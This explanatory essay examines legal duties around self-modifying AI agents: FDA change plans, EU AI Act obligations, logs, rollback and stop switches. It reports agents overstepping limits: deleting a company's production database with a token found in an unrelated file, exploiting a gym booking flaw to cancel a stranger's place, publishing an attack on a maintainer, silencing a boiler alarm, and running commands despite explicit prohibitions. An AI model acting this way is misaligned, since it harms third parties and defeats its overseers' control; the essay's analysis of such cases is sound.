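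The Taskforce takes a fairly conventional view of the standard of care. As A&O Shearman's *AI liability* summarises it, the test is what a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have done. A professional has to act as a reasonable body of the profession would, so the standard changes with professional practice. Courts will probably consider industry guidance, expert evidence, the choice of model and how it was tested. The duty can even require the use of AI. For example, a radiologist who misses a cancer might be in breach for not using an available system that would have detected it.

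Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes the Taskforce's view that a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for what an AI does autonomously, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". The outcome depends heavily on how autonomous the system is and how much supervision it received or should have received. That fits the argument that autonomy calls for more care. However, A&O Shearman reports that the Taskforce also expects courts to struggle to hold AI providers liable at higher levels of autonomy unless tort law develops. The Taskforce therefore seems less confident about liability for the most autonomous agents, where the need for care is greatest.

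It also thinks that the developer of a general-purpose model is unlikely to owe a duty of care for unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses, whereas the developer of a narrow application, such as a tool for reading scans, may well owe one. An application developer that has released safety updates is more likely to have taken on a duty. A&O Shearman points out that this could discourage such updates, but thinks the risk of being found negligent for not releasing them is probably a stronger incentive. A company that continually retrains its product, as Cursor does with Composer, would find it particularly hard to argue that its responsibility ended at release.

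The American project is less advanced. The American Law Institute, which writes the Restatements, announced in 2024 that it would draft principles on civil liability for AI, with Geistfeld in charge. The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* says they will cover bodily injury and property damage, so they would apply to the scalded tenant but not to the man with the Davos sponsorship. The Institute's *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* page lists an advisers' meeting on a preliminary draft for 30 October 2026. The Institute's council and members still have to approve any text. Geistfeld expects the project to take about a decade, though courts may cite the drafts much sooner.

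In the May 2026 interview, Geistfeld said that under the draft, each company's duty of reasonable care depends on which layer of the system it controls. Only the developer of the underlying model can choose the data for its basic training, so the developer must take care in choosing it. A company that trains the model further for law firms must take care over the data it adds, and whoever runs the finished product is usually best placed to monitor it. For systems that evolve, Geistfeld relies on the usual test of whether the company could foresee the general kind of risk.

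That test does not specify whether the robot company should retest after every change or once a year. A learning agent also complicates the layers because it adds its own material after release. The layers can sensibly be extended by giving the duty of care for that material to whoever decided to let the agent learn from it and can inspect it. For an agent that writes its own skills, this is usually the agent builder.

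### Missing numbers and lax customs

Courts almost never have figures like those for the delivery robot. Hand himself applied his formula without numbers, judging from how busy the harbour was, the season and how long the bargee had been away. Such a judgement is harder for learning agents, because even the designer may not know how likely next month's rules are to injure someone.

Many cases do not need precise figures because one side of the comparison is much larger than the other. A cap on refunds costs almost nothing, while an agent with no cap could lose a great deal of money. In closer cases, a court can ask what the designer did to find the figures. The designer usually has the test results and logs, so a company that never measured how its robot's speed changed should not benefit from the missing data. The Taskforce thinks English courts could draw inferences against a defendant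 whose failure to keep records helped cause the uncertainty, although it makes this point about proving causation.

Some people object to the formula even where the numbers are available, because the company saves the cost of the precaution and a stranger suffers the injury. English judges have sometimes been wary for this reason. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), the House of Lords found a cricket club not liable to a woman hit by a ball in the road outside its ground, because the risk was so small. But Lord Reid said that he would not take the difficulty of precautions into account, and that if cricket could not be played somewhere without a substantial risk, it should not be played there at all. Mondaq's *High Court confirms that a defendant need only exercise reasonable care* reports that Australian courts, by contrast, weigh the size and probability of the risk against the expense, difficulty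 and inconvenience of reducing it, along with the defendant's other responsibilities.

If a court cannot calculate, it may fall back on what other companies do, and their habits may be bad. Hand thought that custom should sometimes decide a case, and left open whether it did for bargees at night. But an 1843 decision he cited held a schooner's owners liable for leaving her unattended, although that was the custom of the harbour. Hand had gone further in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), where two tugs lost their barges in a gale they would have avoided with working radios to receive the weather forecast. Hardly any tug owners supplied radios, but Hand held these owners liable anyway, because a whole trade can be too slow to adopt a precaution.

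The limits of industry custom matter especially for learning agents, because the software industry mostly developed its habits around products that stay the same between updates. Thorough testing before release is a good custom for those products, but for an agent that rewrites its instructions on a customer's laptop, it could fall short of reasonable care, as the tugboats without radios did in *The T.J. Hooper*. The usual deference to professional opinion also fits poorly, since agent builders have no common qualification or professional body, and their practices change within months. Geistfeld hopes that new state laws requiring large AI companies to disclose their safety measures will help courts compare companies' practices and reward the better ones.

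Fathom's *Do AI developers have a duty to keep*, an essay on AI liability, raises a further problem with leaving the standard to the courts, which is that judges and juries are not experts in AI and decide what was reasonable only after someone has been hurt. A designer deciding today whether to pay for retests cannot know how a jury will judge that decision in three years. Published standards such as Yao's would make the jury's judgment more predictable. But they could go out of date quickly, so a court would do better to treat compliance as evidence of care than as proof of it.

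A designer can do everything the standard requires and still injure people. With both retests and an attendant, the robot in untested streets has a 0.2% chance of injuring someone each year. A company running 1,000 such robots should expect about two injuries a year, at a total cost of $400,000. If no further precaution were worth its price, the victims would have no claim in negligence. Ketan Ramakrishnan, who is working on the American principles with Geistfeld, defends negligence, with qualifications, as the main basis for holding developers of foundation models liable. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, is more doubtful and asks whether negligence is adequate if reasonable care cannot remove the risk agents pose to third parties. Requiring more precautions would not solve this, because past a certain point they would cost more than the injuries they prevented. The alternative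 is to make the company pay for the two injuries without finding it careless.

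## Duties after release: limits on change, monitoring and withdrawal

The delivery company can hold each robot's risk at 0.2% only if it retests every change for as long as the robot is in use. Most safety regulation relies on a check before sale. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evaluates a medical device at one point and expects it to stay largely the same afterwards. Such a check can miss faults even in products that don't change by themselves. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes a study of 950 AI devices, 60 of which had 182 recalls between them. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation.

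Even a perfect check of a learning agent goes out of date as the agent changes. If a regulator had to approve every later change as it arises, an agent that changes daily could hardly learn. The main regulatory answer is to approve changes in advance. The designer states which changes it will allow, how it will test each one, and what will require a fresh assessment.

### How the FDA's change plans work

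The FDA calls this a predetermined change control plan, and in 2022 Congress gave the agency express power to authorise such plans. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), non-binding guidance that the FDA reissued in August 2025, gives the details. Without a plan, a manufacturer generally has to go back to the FDA before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Plans are optional, but they let a manufacturer make the listed changes without asking again.

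One of the guidance's examples is software for intensive care that monitors a patient's heart trace, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when the patient is becoming unstable. The manufacturer wants fewer false alarms, as the heating agent did when it silenced the boiler's. Its plan has three parts:

1. The *description of modifications* lists the change, which is to retrain the model on more data so that it gives fewer false alarms and still catches nearly as many emergencies. It also says how often updates will happen, whether people or software will install them, and whether every hospital will get the same one.
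2. The *modification protocol* sets out how the manufacturer will collect new data, retrain the model, test it, install the update and inform users. It fixes the pass mark beforehand and keeps the test patients separate from the training patients.
3. The *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination with the others. It might consider, for instance, whether nurses would come to rely more on a quieter alarm.

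The guidance leaves the pass mark blank, but suppose the original software catches 95% of emergencies and the plan tolerates a loss of two percentage points. If $s_0$ is the original detection rate, $s_1$ the new one and $m$ the tolerated loss, the update passes only if

$$\text{lower confidence limit of } (s_1 - s_0) > -m.$$

The test data must make a loss of more than two percentage points unlikely. A score of 94% on a small test is not enough, because the new version's true figure might be 90%. If the update fails because of the change itself, the manufacturer records the failure and does not install the update.

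The FDA wants manufacturers to compare each new version of a device with the original as well as with the version before it. This matters for anything that changes often, because if a manufacturer compared each version only with its predecessor, performance could fall two points with each of ten updates, or twenty points in total.

A plan covers only the changes it lists, even when an unlisted change is an improvement. In the guidance's example, the retrained software turns out to predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer cannot add prediction to the device's approved uses without a new submission, because the plan had no method for testing predictions. If a manufacturer departs from its plan, the device is generally "adulterated and misbranded" in law, and the FDA can go to court to have it seized.

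### A real plan, and devices that change themselves

Fibresolve is software that helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause, from chest scans. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes how the software's maker updated it under an authorised plan. Version 2 also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. On the 300 patients from the original study, it detected 44.6% of cases, against 41.0% for version 1, and correctly ruled out the disease in 88.0% of the other patients, against 86.6%. These gains could be due to chance, but the plan required only that neither figure fall by more than ten points, and the data excluded a fall that large by a wide margin. The maker kept version 1 as a fallback for patients without a lung capacity measurement.

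Ten points is a generous allowance, since a loss that large would have meant missing about a quarter of the cases that version 1 caught. The test also had a 5% chance of passing an update exactly at the limit, which is reasonable for one update every year or two. But if an agent proposes a bad update every hour, and each has an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes in a day is $1 - 0.95^{24}$, or about 71%. The designer of such an agent would need a much stricter test or far fewer updates. The designer would also need fresh test cases, because an agent tested repeatedly on the same ones will tend to keep changes that happen to suit them.

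In principle, these plans can cover a device that changes itself in the field. The guidance includes updates that software makes automatically, which it calls "continuous learning", and updates that make one hospital's device different from another's. It suggests that manufacturers limit what automatic updates can do. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) describes the August 2025 version similarly.

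There is little sign that anyone uses plans this way. When the guidance first came out, Healthcare Dive reported that the AI devices then on the market were "locked", meaning they could not adapt. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, which covers the period to April 2026, found that most planned changes involved retraining, compatibility with more equipment, or improvements to the algorithm. A company can make all of these changes in its own offices, as Fibresolve's maker did.

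Few devices have a plan. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that Patryk Dabek and colleagues found plans for 43 of the 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found 28 plans among 168 devices from 2024 alone, and the radiology review found 22 more from 2025. Together these make 50, more than Dabek's total for all three years, so the researchers must have counted differently. In all of these counts, most devices have no plan.

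The radiology review also found that the public summaries did not mention continuous performance monitoring or the thresholds that would trigger retraining. Manufacturers may have given the FDA these details privately, but a hospital deciding whether to rely on a device that changes would want to know who monitors it and what would make them intervene.

### The EU's rules for systems that keep learning

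The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. It puts most of the duties on the "provider", which roughly means the designer that brings the system to market under its own name. The provider must have the system assessed against the Act's requirements before release. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3 defines this as a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. If a system continues to learn after release, changes that the provider fixed in advance and recorded in the technical documentation do not count as substantial modifications.

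Suppose a company sells an agent that ranks job applicants and learns from managers' decisions about whom to interview. The documentation might let the agent adjust the weight it gives to experience once a week, within set limits, as long as it still passes tests for accuracy and for equal treatment of men and women. Those adjustments would need no new assessment. If the agent instead wrote itself a tool for searching applicants' social media, and the tool made its rankings less accurate, the company would probably need a new assessment. The definition does not depend on who made the change, so it seems to include changes made by the agent. The agent may have ranked hundreds of people with the new tool before the company finds out, so the company has to block unlisted changes or detect them quickly.

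*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how much detail a provider must give about planned changes. A provider could write that the agent "may improve its ranking method", which would cover almost any change. Regulators would do better to follow the FDA and accept only changes specific enough to test.

Article 15 deals with feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs affect what it later learns from. If the hiring agent slightly favours graduates of one university, managers will see more of them near the top of the list and interview more of them. The agent then treats those interviews as evidence that it was right. Its preference can grow every week without any new evidence about who does the job well. Providers must eliminate or reduce this risk as far as possible. The company could show managers some applicants in random order and let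 the agent learn only from those choices.

Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. Some of this data will have to come from deployers. If the provider has reason to think the system no longer complies, Article 20 requires it to correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system, as appropriate. The provider must also report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days of learning of them.

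None of these duties applies to high-risk systems yet. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them. The law firm Cooley says that regulation came into force on 27 July 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that EU safety law already covers. Most systems already on the market by the relevant date will be exempt unless their design changes significantly. It is unclear whether changes a learning agent makes to itself would count as changes to its design.

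### Agents with no stated purpose

Both schemes depend on a stated purpose. The FDA requires changes under a plan to stay within a device's intended use, and the European definition of substantial modification refers to the purpose the provider intended. It is fairly easy to tell whether a change alters the purpose of an intensive care alarm. But a general-purpose agent might both book travel and read medical scans, so almost no change would take it outside its purpose, and no list of tests could cover everything it might do.

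The American scheme has not yet had to deal with this. As of June 2026, the Congressional Research Service found no sign that the FDA had authorised any device based on generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. Some people have suggested regulating such systems more like doctors than like devices. A licence to practise medicine covers a wide range of work, but it is granted on the assumption that the doctor's training and judgement will not change overnight.

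The AI Act partly fills the gap by putting duties on whoever gives the agent a high-risk purpose. If an employer uses a general agent to rank applicants, the employer can become the provider, with all of a provider's duties. This works less well if the employer only asks for help with hiring and the agent writes its own scoring tool unprompted. The Act puts separate duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, including evaluating the models and reducing large-scale risks. Those duties do not depend on a stated purpose, but they concern the model and may not cover what an agent has written in its own files.

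It would be better to base a general agent's plan on what the agent can access and do. The plan could let the agent write skills for arranging files and drafting text without further approval, but require a fresh test before it uses a new payment system or controls new equipment. It could forbid any change to the agent's permissions, spending limits and logs. A permitted skill could still cause harm, but the designer would have definite limits to test and enforce.

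### The engineering behind these duties

Keeping to a plan requires a record of exactly which version of the agent is running, including its memory, instructions, tools and code as well as its weights. Software can compute a "hash" of each file, a short code that almost certainly changes if anything in the file does. If a boiler bursts on 3 March, investigators can then match the hashes recorded that day to saved copies and read the rules in force, or at least rerun the model.

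A log should also show when the agent changed itself, what feedback led to the change and which tests the new version passed. The agent should be able to add entries but not edit or delete them, so the log has to be somewhere the agent does not control.

Designers can release updates in stages, starting with a small group of users and widening it if nothing goes wrong. The size of the first group matters. If an update does harm once in every $1/p$ uses, the chance of seeing at least one case in $n$ uses is

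$$1 - (1 - p)^n,$$

which reaches 95% when $n$ is about $3/p$. To have a good chance of noticing a harm that happens once in a thousand uses, the designer therefore needs about 3,000 uses. A hundred homes with ten uses a day would take three days to provide them. If the agent rewrites itself every hour, it will have changed some seventy times by then, and the results will describe a mixture of versions.

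Retest triggers determine when the designer tests the system again. The FDA's examples are a fixed interval, a certain quantity of new data, and a shift in the data the device receives. For an agent, it makes sense to retest also when it gets a new tool or moves to a new kind of site. Regular tests alone can come too late, as they did for the simulated refund agent. Retesting after the first unusually large refund would probably have caught the problem sooner.

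Rollback means returning the agent to an earlier version. Restoring old weights does little good if the dangerous rule is in the agent's notes, and wiping everything could delete important information, such as a record of the user's nut allergy. Designers should therefore store changes so that one can be reversed without losing the rest. The agent may also learn the same bad rule again unless someone changes the feedback that taught it. Rollback also can't undo actions the agent has already taken, such as sending an email.

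Finally, people need a way to stop the agent. Article 14 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to have, where appropriate, a stop button or something similar that halts them in a safe state. Cutting power to a heating agent in January could leave tenants without heat, so a safe stop would hand control to an ordinary thermostat. The stop function should not depend on the agent, and the agent should not be able to rewrite it.

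### Warning, updating and recalling

A designer may have a duty to take some of these precautions even where no regulator requires them, because a manufacturer's duty of care can continue after sale. In *Walton v British Leyland* (1978), an English case, a wheel came off an Austin Allegro on a motorway and a passenger was severely injured. The manufacturer knew that wheels had come off other Allegros and had told its dealers, but not the owners. The judge held that the manufacturer should have been open about the problem and recalled the cars.

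American law separates warnings from recalls. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, which many states follow at least in part, a seller must give a warning after sale if a reasonable seller would. The conditions are:

1. The seller knows or ought to know that the product poses a substantial risk of harm.
2. It can identify the people who need a warning, and they are probably unaware of the risk.
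3. A warning can reach them, and they can act on it.
4. The risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning them.

Suppose one landlord tells the heating company that its agent has written a skill to silence the pressure alarm. Because the company has every customer's email address and checking for the skill takes only a few minutes, it would have to warn the other landlords, even though the skill may exist in only a few of their buildings. The warning should explain where to look, since most landlords wouldn't know what to do if told only that "your agent may have learned something dangerous". The duty applies whether or not the product was defective when the company sold it, so it is well suited to dangers that a product acquires by learning.

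The *Restatement* sets a much narrower duty to recall. A seller is liable for failing to recall a product only if a statute or regulator ordered the recall, or if the seller began one voluntarily and carried it out carelessly. One reason is that recalling thousands of cars or machines is expensive, and regulators are better placed than juries to decide when it is worthwhile. That reason is weaker for software, which a company can often repair remotely overnight. But the rule makes no exception for software, so an American claimant may do better to argue that the company failed to warn, or that the missing update made the product defective.

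A company that can update an agent remotely must also do so carefully. If the company disables the agent's skill for silencing an alarm but doesn't fix the false alarms that prompted it, the agent may find another way to silence them. A careful repair would fix the sensor problem or prevent the agent from controlling the alarm.

### When the designer cannot see or reach the agent

These duties assume that the designer has some connection to the agent. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download and run them. The developer receives no logs from those copies and cannot repair or delete them. Liu's experiment used an open-weight model, so anyone with suitable hardware could let a copy edit its own weights at home.

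Developers can more easily monitor hosted models, which run on their own computers, but this monitoring is still imperfect. An operator can spread an agent's work across several providers, as MJ Rathbun's operator did, and even a developer with full records can overlook an incident, as Anthropic did.

The developer of an open-weight model can still publish a warning on the download page and release a corrected version, but some users will never see the warning, and some will prefer the old version. A court could hardly blame the developer for failing to repair copies it could not reach. But the developer chose to release the model knowing that it could never recall it, so it has to meet its duty of care mostly before release. It should test how the model behaves when retrained and stripped of its safeguards, and consider giving a limited group access first. If those tests reveal a severe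 danger that no later warning could contain, it should not publish the weights.

There are also safety arguments for open weights. A hospital with its own copy can keep using the exact version it tested, whereas a company hosting the model may replace it without the hospital's agreement. Outside researchers can examine the weights and find faults that the developer missed. Releasing weights is therefore not careless in itself, and the benefits could easily outweigh the loss of control if the model is weak and has few dangerous uses.

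The agent builder may still have a connection to the user's software when the model developer has none. Software that runs an open model on a laptop can check for updates, warn its user about a dangerous skill, and refuse to load instruction files that have changed without approval. Users can usually disable these features, and many would object if the software sent their private files to the builder. But the checks can run on the user's machine, and the builder need only publish a list of known dangers for the software to download.

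The AI Act mostly follows this division. Its exemption for free and open-source AI does not cover high-risk systems, so a company that builds a hiring agent on an open model has a provider's duties to monitor and correct it, wherever the model's developer is based. A hobbyist who downloads a model, connects it to an email account and lets it rewrite its own instructions may have no provider monitoring the agent. The Act also does not count people who use AI for purely personal purposes as deployers. The hobbyist may be the only person able to notice a dangerous change and switch the agent off.

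## What users and deployers owe in unfamiliar settings

The AI Act puts no duties on a hobbyist whose agent rewrites its own instructions, but ordinary negligence law does. The hobbyist did not build the agent and can learn little from its weights, but chose its task, decided which accounts it could use, and can switch it off. In a setting where the designer never tested the agent, those decisions may prevent more harm than anything the designer can still do.

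### Where the duties come from

Negligence law does not usually hold a private user to a professional's standard. In *Wells v Cooper* (1958), a householder had fitted a new handle to his back door. It came off in the hand of a man delivering fish, who fell and hurt himself. The English Court of Appeal compared the householder with a reasonably competent amateur carpenter, and the householder won. But the court added that some work is so specialised, and so dangerous if done badly, that an ordinary person should leave it to an expert. By the same reasoning, someone who uses an agent to sort family photographs need not test it as a company would, but someone who wants one to control a gas boiler should probably get expert help.

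American courts also recognise *negligent entrustment*. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a person is liable for physical harm if they supply a thing to someone they know, or have reason to know, is likely to use it dangerously. The usual example is lending a car to a drunk friend. The rule could cover a parent who gives a powerful agent to a child. It does not quite fit a user who gives an agent a password, because it concerns supplying things to people, and an agent is not a legal person. The user could still be liable in ordinary negligence, and the court would look at much the same facts, namely what the user knew about the agent and what they let it have.

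English courts decide entrustment cases under ordinary negligence law. In *Newton v Edgerley* (1959), a father let his twelve-year-old son have a shotgun but forbade him to use it when other children were around. The boy took it out with friends anyway, and it went off and injured one of them. The court held the father liable because he could not make sure his son would obey and had not taught him how to handle the gun in company. Many people control their agents in a similar way, by writing a rule against something the agent can still do.

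The AI Act is more specific, but only about businesses that use high-risk systems. Under Article 26, an employer whose agent ranks job applicants must follow the provider's instructions, appoint competent people with the authority to oversee the agent, and make sure any data the employer supplies is relevant. The employer must also monitor the agent and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If the employer has reason to think the agent poses a risk, it must suspend use of the agent and inform the provider and the authorities. These duties, like the provider's duties for high-risk systems, begin in December 2027.

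Under Article 25, an employer becomes a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose. The original provider then stops being the provider of that system, but generally has to cooperate with the new one. It is unclear how the rule on modification applies to an agent that learns. If managers' feedback leads the agent to write a new scoring tool, the employer may or may not have "made" that modification. A sensible test would be who decided to allow changes of that kind. By that test, an employer has meaningfully modified the agent if it switched off the provider's limits on learning, but not if it used the agent exactly as the manual describes.

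Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which the Infocomm Media Development Authority launched in January 2026, advises organisations to limit an agent's powers before deploying it, keep people accountable for it, apply technical controls throughout its life, and train its users. It recommends human approval at important points, such as before an irreversible action, and regular checks that the approval still works, because people tend to trust a system too much once it has been reliable for a while. The framework is voluntary, but a court deciding what a careful deployer would have done in 2026 could reasonably consult it.

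### From choosing an agent to switching it off

Suppose the landlord buys an older building whose type of boiler his heating agent has never controlled. He first has to decide whether the agent suits the job. Its good record in his modern flats is weak evidence that it does. If a programmable thermostat would do nearly as well, the agent's extra risk may not be worth taking.

If he still wants to use the agent, he should find out where the builder tested it. He could ask which boilers the tests included and what the agent does when a sensor fails. If he gets no useful answer, he knows that he would be running the first test himself, with tenants in the building.

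The landlord can make that test much safer by leaving the old thermostat in control for a few weeks while the agent only recommends settings. A trial like this can still mislead. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, describes how Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, told her OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails to delete and to do nothing until she approved. This worked well on a small test inbox. But when she used the agent on her real inbox in February, there was so much email that the agent had to condense its memory to keep working. It lost her instruction and started deleting emails. Yue had been more careful than most users, but her test inbox was too small to reveal the problem. The landlord's trial should therefore include a very cold week, when the boiler is working hardest.

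When he puts the agent in control, he should give it only the access it needs. It has to set room temperatures, but it does not need to control the pressure alarm or use his personal email account.

The landlord should also watch the agent more closely at first. By the arithmetic a designer uses to decide how widely to release an update, an agent that has got 30 actions right might still be getting one in ten wrong. After 300 correct actions, it is probably getting fewer than one in a hundred wrong. But if it rewrote its rules after the 200th, he has only 100 observations of the new rules. It makes sense to relax supervision one type of action at a time. He could let the agent change room temperatures without his approval fairly soon, but still require approval for anything he could not reverse.

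A user should read the agent's notes and skills regularly, and also whenever a nuisance suddenly stops, since the agent may have silenced an alarm instead of fixing the fault. If the agent learns by changing its weights, the user cannot read what it has learned, but can give it the same few test problems each month and compare its answers.

If the agent starts behaving dangerously, the landlord has to stop it, return control to the thermostat and warn any tenants at risk. He should save the agent's files before deleting anything, so that the builder can find out what it had learned and warn other landlords.

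A private person also owes reasonable care, but usually has less time and expertise than a business. The table compares what seems reasonable for someone using an agent at home with what Article 26 expressly requires of a business using a high-risk system.

| Duty | Reasonable for a private person | Express duty of a business under Article 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a suitable agent | Read the maker's description and warnings | None |
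| Learn its tested limits | Treat any setting the maker does not mention as untested | Follow the instructions for use |
| Try it where errors can be undone | Use a spare account or a copy of the files | None |
| Limit its access | Withhold passwords and payment details it does not need | None, unless the instructions require it |
| Supervise it in a new setting | Approve anything that affects other people | Appoint competent overseers with authority |
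| Check what it has learned | Read its memory and instruction files now and then | Monitor its operation and keep logs |
| Stop it and report | Switch it off and tell anyone affected | Suspend it and inform the provider and authorities |

Article 26 is weakest before the agent starts work, which is when a business could prevent the most harm. Negligence law therefore still matters for businesses that the Act covers.

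### The attack on the Matplotlib maintainer

The operator of MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh, took one precaution. According to The Shamblog, the operator ran the agent on an isolated machine with its own accounts so that it could not leak the operator's personal data. This protected only the operator, because the agent could still publish anything about other people.

The operator had told the agent to blog often and said that this was a way to "just read what it was doing" without receiving messages. The operator was therefore monitoring the agent through a public blog and could not see a post before the public could. By the operator's account, nobody reviewed the attack before it appeared, though reading a draft would have taken a few minutes.

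The operator also had good reason to expect trouble. The agent's job was to send code to strangers, and the maintainers of public projects reject code every day. Its instruction file, which The Decoder reprinted, told it not to be "an asshole" or leak private information and then added "Everything else is fair game." Anyone who read the file could see that it encouraged confrontation. It remains uncertain whether the operator or the agent wrote the line "Don't stand down", but the operator either gave a combative instruction to an unsupervised agent or failed to check a short file in plain English.

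The operator's most serious failure came after the post. The operator says that when the agent passed on the negative reaction, they replied only "you should act more professional". By then the operator knew something had gone wrong and could have read the post, taken it down and stopped the agent, but left the agent running for six days. Even someone who thinks private users owe very little care before an accident should expect them to do more than this once one has happened.

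### The gym's waiting list

In April 2026 Andrew Bird, an Australian who works for a company that sells AI products, asked an OpenClaw agent running Claude Opus 4.6 to book his gym classes. SigmaLive's *AI agent hacks gym to secure pilates class spot*, which reprints a BBC report, explains that he had previously used the agent for his email, calendar and restaurant bookings. This time it found a way to book classes much further ahead than the gym allowed. Bird was fourth on the waiting list for another class and asked whether the agent could move him up. It replied that it had tested a flaw in the booking software by cancelling the place of the person at the top, so he was now third.

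The order of events affects how much blame Bird deserves. The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* states that the cancellation happened before he asked for anything. But *AI Genie in the Wild* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the original ABC News report, whose wording puts his question first, and TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 4.6 Found a Gym API Flaw* (2026) gives the same order. If the cancellation came first, Bird could have prevented it only by limiting what the agent could do without his approval. If his question came first, he asked for something the gym offered no proper way to get, just after learning that the agent would get round the gym's rules.

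Florian Roth, a security researcher quoted by The Next Web, thinks the story of a rogue agent is misleading for that reason. He has a point, although asking whether something is possible is different from telling an assistant to remove a stranger. If a human assistant had boasted of beating the booking limit, a careful employer would have told them to leave other people's bookings alone, but Bird apparently gave the agent no such instruction.

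Before that warning, it is hard to call anything he did unreasonable, since companies routinely advertise agents as a way to book things. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber security agency, responded to the incident by advising people to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, but booking a gym class seems to be such a task. Its advice to have a person approve an agent's actions, particularly where they might affect other users, would have helped more.

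Bird could have known that the agent was risky. In February, according to TechRepublic, Anthropic warned that the model was sometimes "overly agentic" and took risky actions without asking. The Star's *OpenClaw user says AI went rogue, highlighting risks of agents* (2026) reported that OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, admitted the same month that the software was "simply not done yet". A court might expect someone who works in AI to have seen these warnings, but it probably wouldn't expect that of most gym-goers.

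Some people doubt the whole story. Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout* quotes a popular comment that Bird has an interest in making AI look impressive, and he later deleted his own blog post about it. But the security firm Aikido built an imitation of the booking system with the same two flaws and ran the same model on it ten times. The agent got round the booking limit in nine runs and cancelled another user's reservation in two. Two cancellations in ten runs are compatible with a true rate of about 3% to 56%, and the model would probably have refused more often if Aikido had not turned off its extra reasoning. The test makes Bird's account much more believable but does not prove it.

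Bird behaved fairly well afterwards. He told the agent to undo the cancellation, which it could not do because the software let it remove other people but not add them. He then had it write to the software company about the flaw, and approved the message before it was sent. But according to The Next Web, nobody seems to have contacted the person who lost the place. Bird could have asked the gym to give that person the place back.

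### The deleted database at PocketOS

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental businesses use to manage their bookings. Its founder, Jer Crane, gives the main account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The company was using Cursor's agent with Claude Opus 4.6 in a staging environment, where programmers try out changes away from the live system. The agent had a problem with its login details and decided to solve it by deleting a storage volume. To do this, it used an access token, a kind of password for software, that it had found in an unrelated file. The volume held both the live data and the backups, and the deletion took nine seconds. The next morning, customers arrived to collect their cars, but the rental offices had no record of their bookings.

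PocketOS had taken some care by paying for one of the best models available and forbidding destructive commands in its written rules. Crane had created the token to manage domain names, and he says that Railway, the company's cloud provider, never warned him that any such token could also delete data. If so, it is hard to blame him for not knowing. But an agent working on something else did not need a token for managing domain names, and PocketOS had left this one where the agent could read it. The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets* also criticises the company for storing the token in its code.

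Brinsa (2026) observes in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* that the agent broke its rules but never exceeded its access. *Newton v Edgerley* applies almost exactly. Crane himself lists earlier cases in which Cursor's agents ignored instructions. In one, from December 2025, a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent ran more commands. These cases support Crane's criticism of Cursor, but they also mean that a careful customer could have discovered by April that written prohibitions were unreliable.

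Crane's defence is weakest on backups. Railway documented that deleting a volume also deletes its backups. Crane calls this "buried", but his company held the records that other businesses needed in order to open on a Saturday morning, and its newest separate copy was three months old. The company should have kept a recent copy elsewhere even if it had never used AI, because an employee could have deleted the volume by mistake.

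Railway could have prevented the loss very cheaply. Abdelwahab, writing on Railway's blog, reports that the company later recovered the data. People who deleted a volume through its website already had 48 hours to change their minds, and Railway has now extended this to deletions by software. PocketOS could not have made that change itself, so its carelessness does not excuse Railway's. (How a court would divide the damages is a separate matter.)

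Crane emphasises the agent's "confession", in which it listed the rules it had broken. A language model asked to explain its behaviour will usually give a plausible answer, whether or not that answer describes the actual cause, so the record of the agent's commands is much better evidence.

### Habits that users teach

Nothing in the accounts of the gym or PocketOS suggests that the agent had changed its own rules, and in the MJ Rathbun case this is uncertain. The duty to check what an agent has learned therefore rests less on these accidents than on experiments such as the one with the simulated refund agent.

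An owner who deliberately trains an agent to harass a neighbour is plainly to blame, but accidental teaching is much more common. When MJ Rathbun reported comments from other people, its operator usually answered "you respond, dont ask me". A person would understand this as a request to stop sending trivial messages. An agent that saved it as a permanent preference might also stop asking before it published an accusation. If Bird had thanked his agent for the extra bookings, an agent that kept notes on what pleased him could have recorded that he welcomed getting round a website's limits.

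A user should be liable for such a lesson only if a reasonable person would have realised that the agent might keep it and apply it dangerously. What a reasonable person would realise depends a great deal on the designer. If the agent displays a message that it has saved the rule "never ask before replying", a user who ignores the message is partly to blame for what follows. If it saves the rule in the background, the user may not know that they taught it anything.

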